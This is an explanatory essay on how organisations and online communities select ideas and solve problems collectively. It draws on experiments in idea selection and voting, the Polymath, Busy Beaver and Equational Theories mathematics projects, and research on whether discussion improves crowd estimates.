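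Rietzschel then tried telling people to look for originality and feasibility, and having them cross out weak ideas first, but neither made a difference. Asking for "the most creative" ideas instead of "the best" did help. In a later experiment, 85 people each picked four ideas from the same list of 50, whose average originality was 2.18. People who had to pick "the best" chose ideas averaging 1.96, less original than a random draw. People who had to pick "the most creative" averaged 2.78, though their choices were slightly less feasible (2.79 against 3.00) and left them less satisfied.

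The students could recognise original ideas, as their own originality ratings agreed closely with those of trained raters. But most said they had picked changes they would like to see made. This is understandable, given that the rater's example of a highly original idea was using hypnosis to improve students' concentration, and the example of a highly unoriginal one was teaching in smaller groups. Their choices were no better than chance by the researchers' criteria, but the students were using different criteria. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, summarise the pattern as a preference for feasible ideas over original ones.

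Poor selection can be avoided. *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome this*, from the University of Groningen, describes experiments in which people who chose intuitively picked ideas that were more original than the pool's average, while people who deliberated did not. Both groups picked ideas of above-average usefulness. An organiser who wants originality should at least ask for it explicitly.

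### When voters can see the score

The simplest way to involve a crowd is open voting, in which anyone can vote for any entry and a running total usually appears beside it. Later voters can then see what earlier ones liked and may copy them. Because of this herding, the votes contain less independent information than the same number of separate judgements would.

To measure the effect, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Its 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads and received a random share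 of the visitors, so the songs' popularity should have been similar across the eight worlds if visitors did not influence one another.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than popular songs did among the independent listeners. A song's success also varied more from world to world than chance differences between audiences could explain. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Songs that the independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

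*Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity chart so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs regained their popularity. A burst of early votes can therefore be enough to rig an idea contest.

If the vote is meant to find the best entry, organisers should hide the totals until voting closes and show each voter the entries in a different random order. Visible totals do less harm when several entries would serve equally well and the community mainly needs to settle on one.

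### Comparing two ideas at a time

Even with hidden totals, an open vote favours entries that arrived early, because more people have seen them. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) describe a method that reduces this problem. Visitors to their website, All Our Ideas, see two ideas and choose the better one, then see another pair, for as long as they like. They can also add ideas, which join the pool once the organiser approves them. The site shows pairs with few votes more often so that new ideas can catch up. Nobody can choose which pair comes next, so it takes many votes to promote a favourite.

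An idea's score estimates its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival:

*score = 100 × (wins + 1) ÷ (wins + losses + 2)*

The extra 1 and 2 give every new idea a starting score of 50 and prevent a single vote from moving it to 0 or 100. The invented example below has four suggestions for a city, the last of which arrived late.

| Idea | Wins | Losses | Share won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open schoolyards as playgrounds | 28 | 14 | 67% | 66 |
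| Plant more street trees | 19 | 23 | 45% | 45 |
| Make big buildings save energy | 14 | 27 | 34% | 35 |
| Let docked ships use mains power | 4 | 1 | 80% | 71 |

The ships are in first place after only five votes. If they lose their next comparison, against the schoolyards, their score falls to 62.5 and the schoolyards lead with 67. An organiser should check the number of votes before announcing a winner. Under the formula, someone who votes 100 times also has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once, and a win over a weak idea counts as much as a win over a strong one. Salganik and Levy built a fuller statistical model that corrects both faults but takes hours to run. In their two case studies, its scores correlated at about 0.95 with the formula's scores.

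One of those studies was for the New York City Mayor's Office, which started with 25 ideas for a greener city. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and proposed 464 more ideas, of which the office accepted 244. With 269 ideas there are 36,046 possible pairs, so the average pair received less than one response, but each idea appeared more than 200 times, enough for a usable ranking. Residents proposed eight of the top ten. Their ideas scored lower on average than the office's own, but there were far more of them and their scores varied more widely, which would be expected to put more of them at the top.

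A high score shows that voters like an idea, but doesn't show that it would work. The winner in New York was a ban on fracking (a way of drilling for gas) in the area that supplies the city's drinking water. Officials said they already talked about protecting that area, but in vaguer words. The voters were volunteers, not a representative sample of residents. The site keeps voting and results on separate screens, but visitors could look at the ranking whenever they liked, so it probably still influenced some votes. All Our Ideas still hosts new surveys in 2026, many of them for ranking athletes.

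### Striking out the worst

Rating ideas takes time. In an experiment reported in *High-Speed Idea Filtering with the Bag of Lemons* (Klein and Garcia, 2015), people took 75 minutes on average to rate 48 ideas on a scale of 1 to 5. At that speed, each rater would need 26 hours to rate 1,000 ideas.

Klein and Garcia tested a faster method on current and former members of a university laboratory, who judged ideas for making the lab more productive. An expert committee had already identified 19 of the 48 ideas as good. About 20 people rated every idea, another 20 or so gave ten "stars" to the ideas they thought most likely to be excellent, and a similar group gave ten "lemons" to the least likely. Everyone could earn money by matching the committee. Accuracy in the table below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen good idea above a randomly chosen poor one, so guessing would score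 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lemons for the worst ideas | 0.89 | 24 |
| A rating for every idea | 0.74 | 75 |
| Ten stars for the best ideas | 0.62 | 25 |

Klein and Garcia's explanation is that an excellent idea has to be good in every respect, including ones a rater knows nothing about, while a single fatal flaw is enough to rule an idea out. An accountant can reject a scheme as too expensive without understanding the engineering. If the raters know about different things, the lemons they give to bad ideas will together cover most of the flaws.

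Differences in the task may explain why this worked when crossing out weak ideas did nothing for Rietzschel's students. Each student was working alone on their own ideas and still had to name a favourite at the end. Klein and Garcia pooled about 20 people's verdicts and only had to separate the better 40% of the list from the rest. Lemons are a good way to shorten a list, but someone still has to choose the best of the ideas that remain.

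Later work supports using lemons for a first cut. *When Crowds Give You Lemons* (2018) combined lemon voting with a way of spreading voters' attention over different kinds of idea. In a field test, this method removed half the entries and kept 94% of the top ones, where random deletion would have kept about 50%. In experiments with 850 people, Lukumon and Klein's *Crowd-sourced idea filtering with Bag of Lemons* (2023) found that accuracy depends on how many lemons each person gets, so organisers should test the number first. They can also save effort by assigning extra raters to the ideas that earlier raters were most likely to have misplaced, which was the best procedure in simulations for *Adaptive Idea Screening Using Consumers*.

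### Trading in ideas

Companies can also let employees bet on ideas. *Sourcing, Filtering, and Evaluating New Product Ideas* (Soukhoroukova, Spann and Skiera, 2012) describes an idea market at a large technology company, where each new proposal became a virtual share. Employees could buy shares in ideas they thought were underpriced, which pushed the price up, and sell shares in ideas they thought were overpriced. More than 500 people from 17 countries took part, proposing and trading new products, business ideas, and technologies that might matter to the company in ten years' time. The price of a technology represented the percentage of revenue it would influence by then.

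A prediction market on an election can pay its traders once the votes are counted. The organiser of an idea market can't wait ten years to see how an idea turns out, and an idea that the company turns down never earns any revenue to measure. The organiser has to reward traders by another standard, such as the closing price or a panel's verdict. Both standards reward traders for guessing what others will think, and traders can see the price throughout. A trader who believes the crowd is wrong can bet against it, but will profit only if the crowd or the panel comes to agree in time.

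Soukhoroukova and colleagues call the method feasible and promising, and conclude that it reduces the number of ideas managers have to consider. They judged the market partly by employees' willingness to contribute and partly by indicators of the ideas' expected commercial success. These results are good evidence that employees will use such a market, but weaker evidence that its prices identify the right products.

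### Crowds against experts

Handing the choice to experts doesn't remove the problem, because experts have preferences too. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports on a grant competition at a leading research university that assigned proposals to reviewers at random, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. The second finding contradicts the academic folklore, recalled in *Evaluating New Ideas* (Foss, 2014), that reviewers protect their own discipline and attack others. Because the assignment was random, specialists' lower scores can't be explained by their having received weaker proposals. The lower scores for novelty are harder to interpret, because novel projects may fail more often, in which case some caution is sensible.

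Crowds and experts can agree on which projects to fund. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Mollick and Nanda (2014) asked a national panel of experts to assess theatre projects (120 of them, according to Knowledge at Wharton) that had sought money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The experts' assessments and the crowd's funding decisions largely agreed. Where they differed, according to the published version of the paper, the crowd was usually willing to fund a project that the experts would have refused, and those projects turned out about as well as the ones both groups favoured.

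This is a good result for crowds, but the setting suited them. The backers were spending their own money on plays they might go to see, so their enthusiasm was evidence of an audience. They would know much less about a chemical process. Mollick and Nanda also found that there was an "art" to raising money from a crowd, so a skilful pitch may have helped some weak projects.

Software can also make a first cut. NIM's *Smarter Idea Selection*, a guide for companies that run idea contests, recommends measuring how much each entry's vocabulary differs from that of the others. Experts tend to give higher ratings to ideas in more typical words, so a company can discard the oddest entries first and decide how many good ideas it will risk losing to save time. The guide advises discarding fewer entries in unfamiliar fields. This caution matters because a filter that matches experts' ratings will also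 reproduce any prejudice they have against novelty. Outsiders are also likely to use unusual words, so such a filter might have excluded the crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem on InnoCentive.

### Checking the rejects

Most of these tests compare one set of opinions with another. The lemons method's choices matched a committee's, and the choices of Kickstarter's backers matched a panel's. If the committee undervalues original ideas, a method that agrees with it perfectly will undervalue them too.

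Sales exist only for ideas that somebody developed, and they depend on much besides the idea, which limits their value as a more objective test. *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter* (American Marketing Association, 2017) explains that a product may hardly resemble the original idea by the time it reaches the market, and that some people believe enough marketing can sell even a bad one. Mollick and Nanda could follow the plays that the crowd funded against the experts' advice, but they had no comparable record for plays that the experts liked and the crowd refused.

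A fair test therefore needs information about the rejected entries. The most direct method is to have several people rate every entry without knowing who wrote it, how many votes it received or whether it was chosen. If that costs too much, they can rate a random sample of the rejects instead of all of them. Suppose a crowd cuts 1,000 entries to 100, and blind raters find five excellent ideas among the survivors. That result alone doesn't show whether the crowd kept every excellent idea or lost most of them. If the raters then read 90 of the 900 rejects and find two more excellent ideas, the best estimate is that the crowd rejected 20 excellent ideas, although with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from two or three to about 70. Where a trial is cheap, the organiser can also develop a few randomly chosen rejects alongside the winners.

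## Organising a community around one hard problem

Choosing among contributions is easier in mathematics than in product design, because a competent reader can usually tell whether a proof is valid. The clearest cases of online communities producing new knowledge are also in mathematics. In 2009, the readers of a blog found a new proof of a difficult theorem. In 2024, a group of mostly programmers and students settled a question about simple computing machines that people had worked on seriously since the 1980s. By April 2025, more than fifty people had worked out 22 million small results in algebra. All three communities worked in public and let anyone join. They checked members' work in different ways, which affected how much they could accept.

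### A proof built from blog comments

On 27 January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative mathematics" was possible. Large groups had already shared out jobs that divide easily, such as searching for large prime numbers on thousands of PCs, but Gowers asked about a problem "that does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks" (quoted in Michael Nielsen, *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*).

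Gowers chose as the first test the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. He compared it to playing tic-tac-toe alone and trying to lose, according to Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010). On the usual board of nine squares, you can fill six without completing a line of three. Adding dimensions turns the board into a cube of 27 cells, then a four-dimensional block of 81, and so on. The theorem implies that the share of cells you can fill without completing a line shrinks towards zero as the dimensions increase. A proof had existed since 1991, but it relied on advanced tools from another field. Gowers wanted one that used only combinatorics, at first for an important special case.

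*Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, an article in SIAM News, describes the ground rules. Comments were to be short and clear, each containing one idea or only the germ of one. People were to put off technical work until it was clearly necessary, and generally to avoid comments that took pen and paper to think through. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, quote two more rules, that a thought could be "tentative, incomplete, or even incorrect" and that an ideal comment would be a "quantum of progress". Varshney notes in *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) that Gowers also discouraged people from working alone at length without reporting back. The ideal was to solve the problem "with no single individual having to think all that hard".

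The discussion took place in the comments on the blogs of Gowers and Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA. A wiki held links, background material and arguments too long for a comment. In an article for Nature, excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009), Gowers and Nielsen described the blogs and wiki as a shared short-term working memory. Nielsen had expected a single stream of comments to be too restrictive. The stream was sometimes hard to follow, but he thought it kept the conversation from fragmenting.

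Six weeks later, Gowers announced that the problem was "probably solved". The participants had gone beyond the special case and found a new proof of the whole theorem, which was already known. They took a different route from the one Gowers had first suggested. Writing up the proof took about six months, and the paper appeared under the joint pseudonym D.H.J. Polymath. Another mathematician, Tim Austin, soon released another proof and cited the project as crucial to it.

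Gowers thought the work went quickly because an approach that looks promising to one expert often looks hopeless to another, so public comments can save weeks of effort on an idea that won't work.

### Who did the work

Counts of participants in Polymath1, as the project became known, differ because they measure different things. After one week, Nielsen found nearly 300 substantive comments and about 14 people who had contributed mathematics. After seven weeks and more than 1,000 comments, Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted 23 people on the wiki's timeline with notable mathematical contributions. Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice*, counted fewer than fifty active participants over the whole project. Scientific American reported that six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. Gowers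 had expected dozens of contributors and got "a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The Polymath Project*, found that a small share of users wrote most of the content, but that almost everyone contributed something highly influential. According to Pease and colleagues, who describe the analysis more fully, a comment counted as important if it was a milestone on the timeline or contributed to one, set off many other comments, or usefully linked other contributions. Some people wrote very little but made very important comments, and seniority did not correlate with how much people wrote or how important their comments were. The measure is imperfect because people may be quicker to answer a famous mathematician than a stranger.

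Cranshaw and Kittur also found that leadership was important to the project's success. Gowers and Tao summarised progress, judged which parts of the last thread were relevant and suggested where to go next, besides doing much of the mathematics. Gowers led the search for a proof while, in parallel, Tao led the calculation of exact limits for boards with few dimensions. Attempts to divide either strand further mostly failed, apart from a group Tao set up to read background papers. The core participants joined very early, probably because the growing mass of technical comments made it hard for newcomers to join later.

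Tao also organised "mini-polymath" projects, where people collaborated on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. These problems are hard, but participants knew that each had a solution that needed no advanced mathematics, and they solved every one. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, compared the two kinds of project and found that a few people wrote a larger share of the comments on research problems than on Olympiad problems. They also trained software to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The software did better than simple baselines and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics, but the task was hard, so a leader may not recognise the crucial comment.

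### The projects that stalled

Gowers's rules and tools were not enough to make the later Polymath projects go as well as the original. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by the participants, reports very mixed results. Polymath4 aimed to find large prime numbers faster by a method that doesn't rely on chance. It produced a modest partial result but never beat the fastest known method. Several other projects began with as much activity as Polymath1 but then ran into obstacles nobody could get past, and too few people stayed to keep them going. Polymath7, on a problem about how heat spreads through a triangle, stalled in this way, though another mathematician later used some of its ideas in a paper.

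Polymath8 was much more successful. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, ever run out. In May 2013, news spread that Yitang Zhang had proved that pairs at most 70 million apart never run out. People began lowering that number in the comments on a blog post by Scott Morrison, and Tao and others turned the effort into a Polymath project. They split the work into five parts, which Tao compared to a factory production line. When one group improved an estimate, the next used it to get a stronger result about primes, and so on until the last group calculated a new maximum gap. That maximum fell daily for several weeks and eventually settled at 4,680.

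Some contributors brought earlier work. Thomas Engelsma shared a database from calculations over a decade old, which the last group could use. Philippe Michel and three colleagues supplied a better way to handle one of the estimates. Michel wrote that without the project they would never have dared to publish such a technical improvement, and would most likely have forgotten it. An open call can bring out solutions that already exist in mathematics, as it can on InnoCentive.

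The next big advance came from outside the project. James Maynard had read several of its posts while studying Zhang's work, but did not intend to compete with it. Working alone, he cut the gap to 600 with a simpler method that did not need the hardest part of the project's argument. Tao had independently begun reaching similar conclusions. Maynard then joined a second phase of the project, which lowered the gap to 246. The project was very good at improving the results of an existing method, but the new method came from people thinking on their own, which Gowers's rules had discouraged. Kloumann and colleagues were similarly concerned that pressure to post quickly may have made the collaboration less natural for researchers.

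The participants also describe drawbacks. Tao shelved another research project, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT spent most of a summer on this one. Everyone's mistakes stayed online, including several "proofs" Gergely Harcos posted of an inequality that turned out to be false. Maynard and Pace Nielsen, neither of whom had a secure academic post, warned others in that position that a hiring or tenure committee might give them little credit.

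Checking the work also took a lot of effort. The first Polymath8 paper was 163 pages long, and no participant had needed to absorb all of it during the research. Emmanuel Kowalski read every line and redid the calculations, finding only one rather minor mathematical mistake. The journal's referees then found a few more slips. Kowalski feared that a paper of this length could contain serious errors if its sections were written independently, without someone like Tao to coordinate them.

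### The Busy Beaver Challenge

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, following a small table of instructions. Suppose the table has five rows, called states, and the tape holds only 0s and 1s and starts with a 0 in every cell. Some of these machines run for ever. The fifth Busy Beaver value is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before stopping.

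In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this was the record, someone had to show that every other five-state machine either stops no later or never stops. There are nearly 17 trillion possible instruction tables for these machines. Even after removing duplicates and ignoring instructions that a machine never reaches, 181,385,789 machines remain. No single procedure can tell for every Turing machine whether it will stop.

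The earlier attempts were hard for others to check. In 2003, Georgi Georgiev published a program that left only 43 machines undecided, but its roughly 6,000 lines of code were undocumented. In 2008, Joachim Hertel claimed to have only 100 left after settling 900 by hand, but he apparently never released those 900 proofs.

Tristan Stérin launched the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022 to solve the problem in public. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Contributors wrote "deciders", programs that recognise a particular kind of behaviour and so settle whole families of machines at once. For example, a machine that only ever moves right along the blank tape never stops. The organisers accepted a decider only if it had a written proof of correctness and someone else had independently reproduced it with matching results. The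 website supplied a database of machines and showed how many remained undecided. Blanchard and colleagues say this number clearly encouraged people to contribute.

People could use any programming language and remain anonymous. Most contributors had no academic affiliation, and most never met in person. About 400 people have written messages on the project's chat server, but a much smaller group made the key contributions. Typically one person or a few people developed a decider and shared it with the rest. Volunteers called "research maintainers" kept track of the results, but many newcomers still said that the chaotic discussion overwhelmed them.

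None of the deciders could settle thirteen of the machines, so those machines needed individual proofs. One falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 10⁵¹ steps. Several contributors began writing proofs in Coq (now called Rocq), proof-assistant software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Most of the community thought that checking the full list of machines in Coq would take too much computing. In spring 2024, a contributor known only as mxdys surprised them by releasing a complete proof that checked the full list in Coq. At first, it took about 13 hours to run on an ordinary laptop.

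The Coq proof made the project's database and its rule about independent reproduction obsolete. Sceptics who trusted Coq no longer had to trust hundreds of contributors or repeat their calculations. They only had to read a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions. mxdys assembled the final proof and added many new ideas, but the proof also incorporated almost all the work of the previous two years, including twelve of the thirteen individual proofs, by Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen. Credit for the result therefore belongs to both mxdys and the wider community.

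### Twenty-two million questions in algebra

The idea for the Equational Theories Project came from a question on MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians answer each other's research questions. MathOverflow handles small problems without setting up a project for each. *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics? (2013)* explains that the site's house rules call for precise questions with a clear answer, and that users' ratings add up to a public reputation. The person asking usually believes that someone in the community already knows the answer, so the site often works like a broadcast search. But people also build on each other's answers. Pease and colleagues report that a study of 150 problems on the site by Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut found contributors supplying information, clarifying questions, and criticising, revising or extending answers.

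The project was about which laws in algebra imply others. An operation that combines two things into one, such as addition, may obey laws such as the commutative law, by which *x* combined with *y* gives the same result as *y* combined with *x*. The "constant" law, by which every combination gives the same result, implies the commutative law because the order can't matter. A single counterexample is enough to refute an implication. Addition shows that the commutative law doesn't imply the constant law, because it is commutative but 1 + 1 and 1 + 2 are different.

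There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. Tao launched the project in September 2024 to find out whether each law implies each of the others, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that the participants had answered all of them by 14 April 2025. About 37% of the implications are true.

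Most of the implications were easy to settle. A computer search through every operation on two, three or four elements produced counterexamples to more than 96% of the false ones. The participants also did not need to prove every true implication separately, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. About 600,000 proofs and refutations covered the whole set. But perhaps two dozen of the false implications needed delicate constructions, each invented for that case. The hardest took several months, and its final proof ran to over 4,000 lines. Contributors also tried to answer the same questions for finite sets only. When Bolan and colleagues wrote in December 2025, one of these questions and its mirror image were still open.

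Human moderators could never have checked 22 million results, so the organisers required contributors to submit their work in Lean, another proof assistant. This let the project accept proofs from strangers and from software without trusting either. Polymath's leaders, by contrast, had read and combined people's comments themselves.

### Managing the Equational Theories Project

In an earlier, smaller project to check a known proof in Lean, Tao posted lists of tasks in a chat forum and recorded by hand who had claimed each one, which took a lot of time. The organisers of the Equational Theories Project automated much of this. They posted tasks on a public board, and contributors claimed them by leaving a comment. Software made sure that only one person held each task, and anyone who got stuck could give theirs up. Software also checked each submitted proof, and a reviewer read the submission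 before adding it to the shared collection. Discussion stayed in one chat forum. Other tools showed which implications were still open, and one let people test a possible counterexample immediately.

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. It also doesn't check the programs that collect results and draw charts, where a small error could generate many false conjectures and misdirect people's work. So the maintainers had to review definitions and code, as well as create tasks, welcome newcomers, help people who got stuck and repair the automation. Bolan and colleagues compare the role to that of the lead scientist and senior researchers in a large experiment. It required people who understood the mathematics, the software and administration, and it left them little time for their own research.

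Their main regret is that they didn't have a proper team of maintainers from the start. With too few reviewers, they made design choices that were hard to undo. For example, contributors built their own version of a mathematical structure before realising that Lean's standard library already had one, and by then replacing their own no longer seemed worthwhile. They may also have missed some insights because of automation, since a computer could settle a question before anyone looked for a more interesting proof.

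### Which conditions matter

The projects suggest five conditions for solving a problem in the open: parts that people can work on separately, an easy way to check contributions, ways for newcomers to join, people to maintain the project, and progress that everyone can see.

| Condition | Polymath1 | Busy Beaver Challenge | Equational Theories Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable parts | Two main strands | Families of machines | Millions of separate questions |
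| Checking | Mathematicians read the comments | Independent reproduction, then Coq | Lean, with human review |
| Ways in for newcomers | Wiki and summaries, but most core members joined early | Any programming language, but many felt overwhelmed | Simple algebra and a list of open tasks |
| Maintainers | Mainly Gowers and Tao | Volunteer research maintainers | A small team, too small at first |
| Visible progress | A timeline of milestones | A count of undecided machines | Counts of unanswered questions |

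Polymath1 succeeded with few separable parts, so they can't be essential, but they did allow a project to absorb far more work. Bolan and colleagues also credit the wide range of difficulty among the parts of their project, because a method that failed on a hard implication often solved a batch of easier ones. On a single hard problem, a failed method may leave nothing that others can use.

The evidence that it helps to have a number that shows progress is also mixed. Sutherland thought that the shrinking gap kept Polymath8 moving, and Tao admitted the appeal of claiming a world record after ten minutes' work, but Polymath1 succeeded without such a number. Tracking a number can also lead people to make small improvements to the current method when a new one would be more valuable, although Polymath8's search for small gains didn't stop Maynard from finding a new method.

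The strongest case is for making work easy to check. Every successful project did this in some form, and each move towards automatic checking let people build on more work without reading all of it. But easy checking can't explain why some mathematical projects succeeded and others stalled, because the stalled ones could check proofs too. They also had the open blogs and the wiki, but they lacked an idea that got past the obstacle, which no form of organisation guarantees.

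Sutherland called the features of Polymath8 sufficient "at least in this case", but did not suggest that all of them were necessary. That caution is right, because the well-documented projects are a biased sample. People write long papers about projects that work, while a stalled project may leave only an abandoned comment thread. The organisers of the Equational Theories Project also chose its question because it suited a crowd and computers. According to Inverse's *Dream Teams*, Kittur called the original Polymath "a bit of a perfect storm", as it began when people were trying out new ways of working together online. Renaissance Philanthropy describes an attempt, *Polymath Plus*, to revive the format with machine-assisted checking, which may show whether the conditions can be reproduced.

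Programmes that record their failures would give a fairer picture. CrowdMath, which MIT PRIMES and the Art of Problem Solving started in 2016, takes on a few unsolved problems each year. *CrowdMath (2026)*, a dataset of its discussions, labels mistaken proofs as well as questions, partial progress and completed proofs. However, the organisers choose problems they think are approachable, so the programme's success rate wouldn't apply to harder ones. Thomas Bloom's online index of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős also records which ones remain unsolved. It listed 685 of 1,105 as open in October 2025, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5 (2025)*. AI models are now solving open problems too, which makes the community's own contribution harder to measure.

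None of the three projects had a control group, so nobody knows what the same mathematicians would have achieved in the same hours, working alone or in small teams. Maynard's result shows that this alternative can be very productive, but judging it by one success is as selective as judging open projects by Polymath1. A fair test would use problems that experts judge to be about equally hard and suitable for collaboration. The organisers would assign some at random to open projects and the rest to small teams with the same total hours, counting maintainers' time, and publish every result, including the problems that nobody solved.

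## Deciding whether contributors should discuss before answering

Many psychology experiments, unlike the mathematical projects, compare people who talk with similar people who work apart. They usually ask questions of fact, such as how many murders a country recorded or how tall a building is. Their results seem to contradict each other. In one experiment, seeing other people's answers appeared to undermine the wisdom of the crowd. In another, the average answer of four small groups that talked for a minute was more accurate than the average of 1,400 people who had not talked. Differences in how people communicated and what the researchers measured explain much of the contradiction. Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions of judgement, but the brainstorming experiments already give a reason for people to start alone when the aim is to produce ideas.

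### What discussion adds and what it costs

When contributors answer without talking to each other, the crowd's answer can still be improved. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* collected more than 500,000 responses to 1,000 questions and found that the crowd's answer ranked, on average, at about the 65th percentile of individual answers. Discussion can add facts that only one member knows. If five people are guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower and one has read that it is about as tall as an 80-storey building, the other four can use that fact to improve their guesses. Arguments can also expose errors. Someone who guessed 3,000 metres may lower their guess after hearing that this is the height of a mountain.

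The cost is independence. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites Hogarth's result from 1978 that the benefit of averaging depends on how expert the members are and how independent they are. A formula shows how much independence matters. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A crowd of *n* equally good people is then worth this many independent ones:

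*effective crowd size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

If each person's error has variance V, the average of *n* independent errors has variance V ÷ n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is V × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n, because averaging can't remove the error people share. With r = 0.2, the average of 100 people's errors has the same variance as the average from about five independent people (100 ÷ 20.8). Another 900 people would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent people can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is five.

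People's errors can be correlated even if they answer separately, since they may all have read the same newspaper. Discussion usually raises this correlation, *r*, further, but can also make each person more accurate. Suppose 100 people have a typical error of 10 and *r* = 0.2, so their average has a typical error of about 4.6. They then talk, and *r* rises to 0.6. If their typical individual error falls to 7, the error of the average still rises to 5.4. If it falls to 5, the error of the average falls to 3.9. The same discussion can therefore appear helpful in an experiment that measures individual accuracy and harmful in one that measures the accuracy of the average.

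### Facts that stay unshared

Groups often fail to use what their members know. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. The members of each group still had all the facts between them, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

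Chance is part of the explanation. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one member comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, because any of them can mention it (1 − 0.7⁴). The way the facts were divided also led most members to favour a weaker candidate from the start, so many groups already agreed and had little reason to look further.

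Later research supports this result. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of the problem and found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. Voting without talking wouldn't have helped the students, because most of them preferred the wrong candidate before the discussion began. They needed to exchange facts, and ordinary conversation didn't get them to do it.

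### Seeing other people's numbers

The experiment most often cited against social influence involved no discussion. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about geography and crime in Switzerland. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between answers, the students saw the group's average, all 12 estimates or nothing, depending on the question.

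Students who saw others' estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group's error hardly changed. The truth more often lay near the edge of the group's range of answers or outside it, so the close agreement would have misled an outsider.

By the identity behind Galton's ox, if the variance of the answers falls while the error of their average stays the same, the members' average squared error must fall by as much as the variance. So seeing each other's answers made the individual students more accurate on average, even though it didn't improve the crowd's answer.

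The choice of average matters too. Most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. For example, there were 198 murders in Switzerland in 2006, but the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses to limit the effect of huge ones, and got 174. By this measure, the crowd's first guesses were already good, which left little room for improvement. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) reanalysed the data using the ordinary average and found that this average moved closer to the truth in 72% of cases.

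### Ninety seconds of chat

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, let people exchange reasons as well as numbers. Students at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building. About 90 worked alone and answered each question twice. Nearly 190 others answered alone, chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10, and then answered again in private. During the chat, they could see each other's estimates and confidence.

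People who chatted before answering again gave more accurate second answers on 12 of the 16 questions, while people who worked alone improved on none. In groups paid for the group's accuracy, the median error in estimates of the tallest building's height fell from 2,093 feet to 948. The least accurate members changed their estimates most, and the most accurate usually changed less than the others. On every question, however, the groups' second-round estimates were less accurate than the best member's first answer.

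These figures describe individuals; the group's average improved in only 55% of the discussions in the reanalysis by Becker and colleagues. Gürçay and colleagues also found a benefit in the Zurich data when they applied their own measure and tests to it. When they applied the Zurich measure to their own data, they reached virtually the same conclusions as Lorenz had about his. The two experiments therefore conflict much less than their titles suggest. Both support letting people share their answers if the aim is to make each person better informed. The case for sharing is much weaker if the organiser only wants one combined number.

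### Many small discussions

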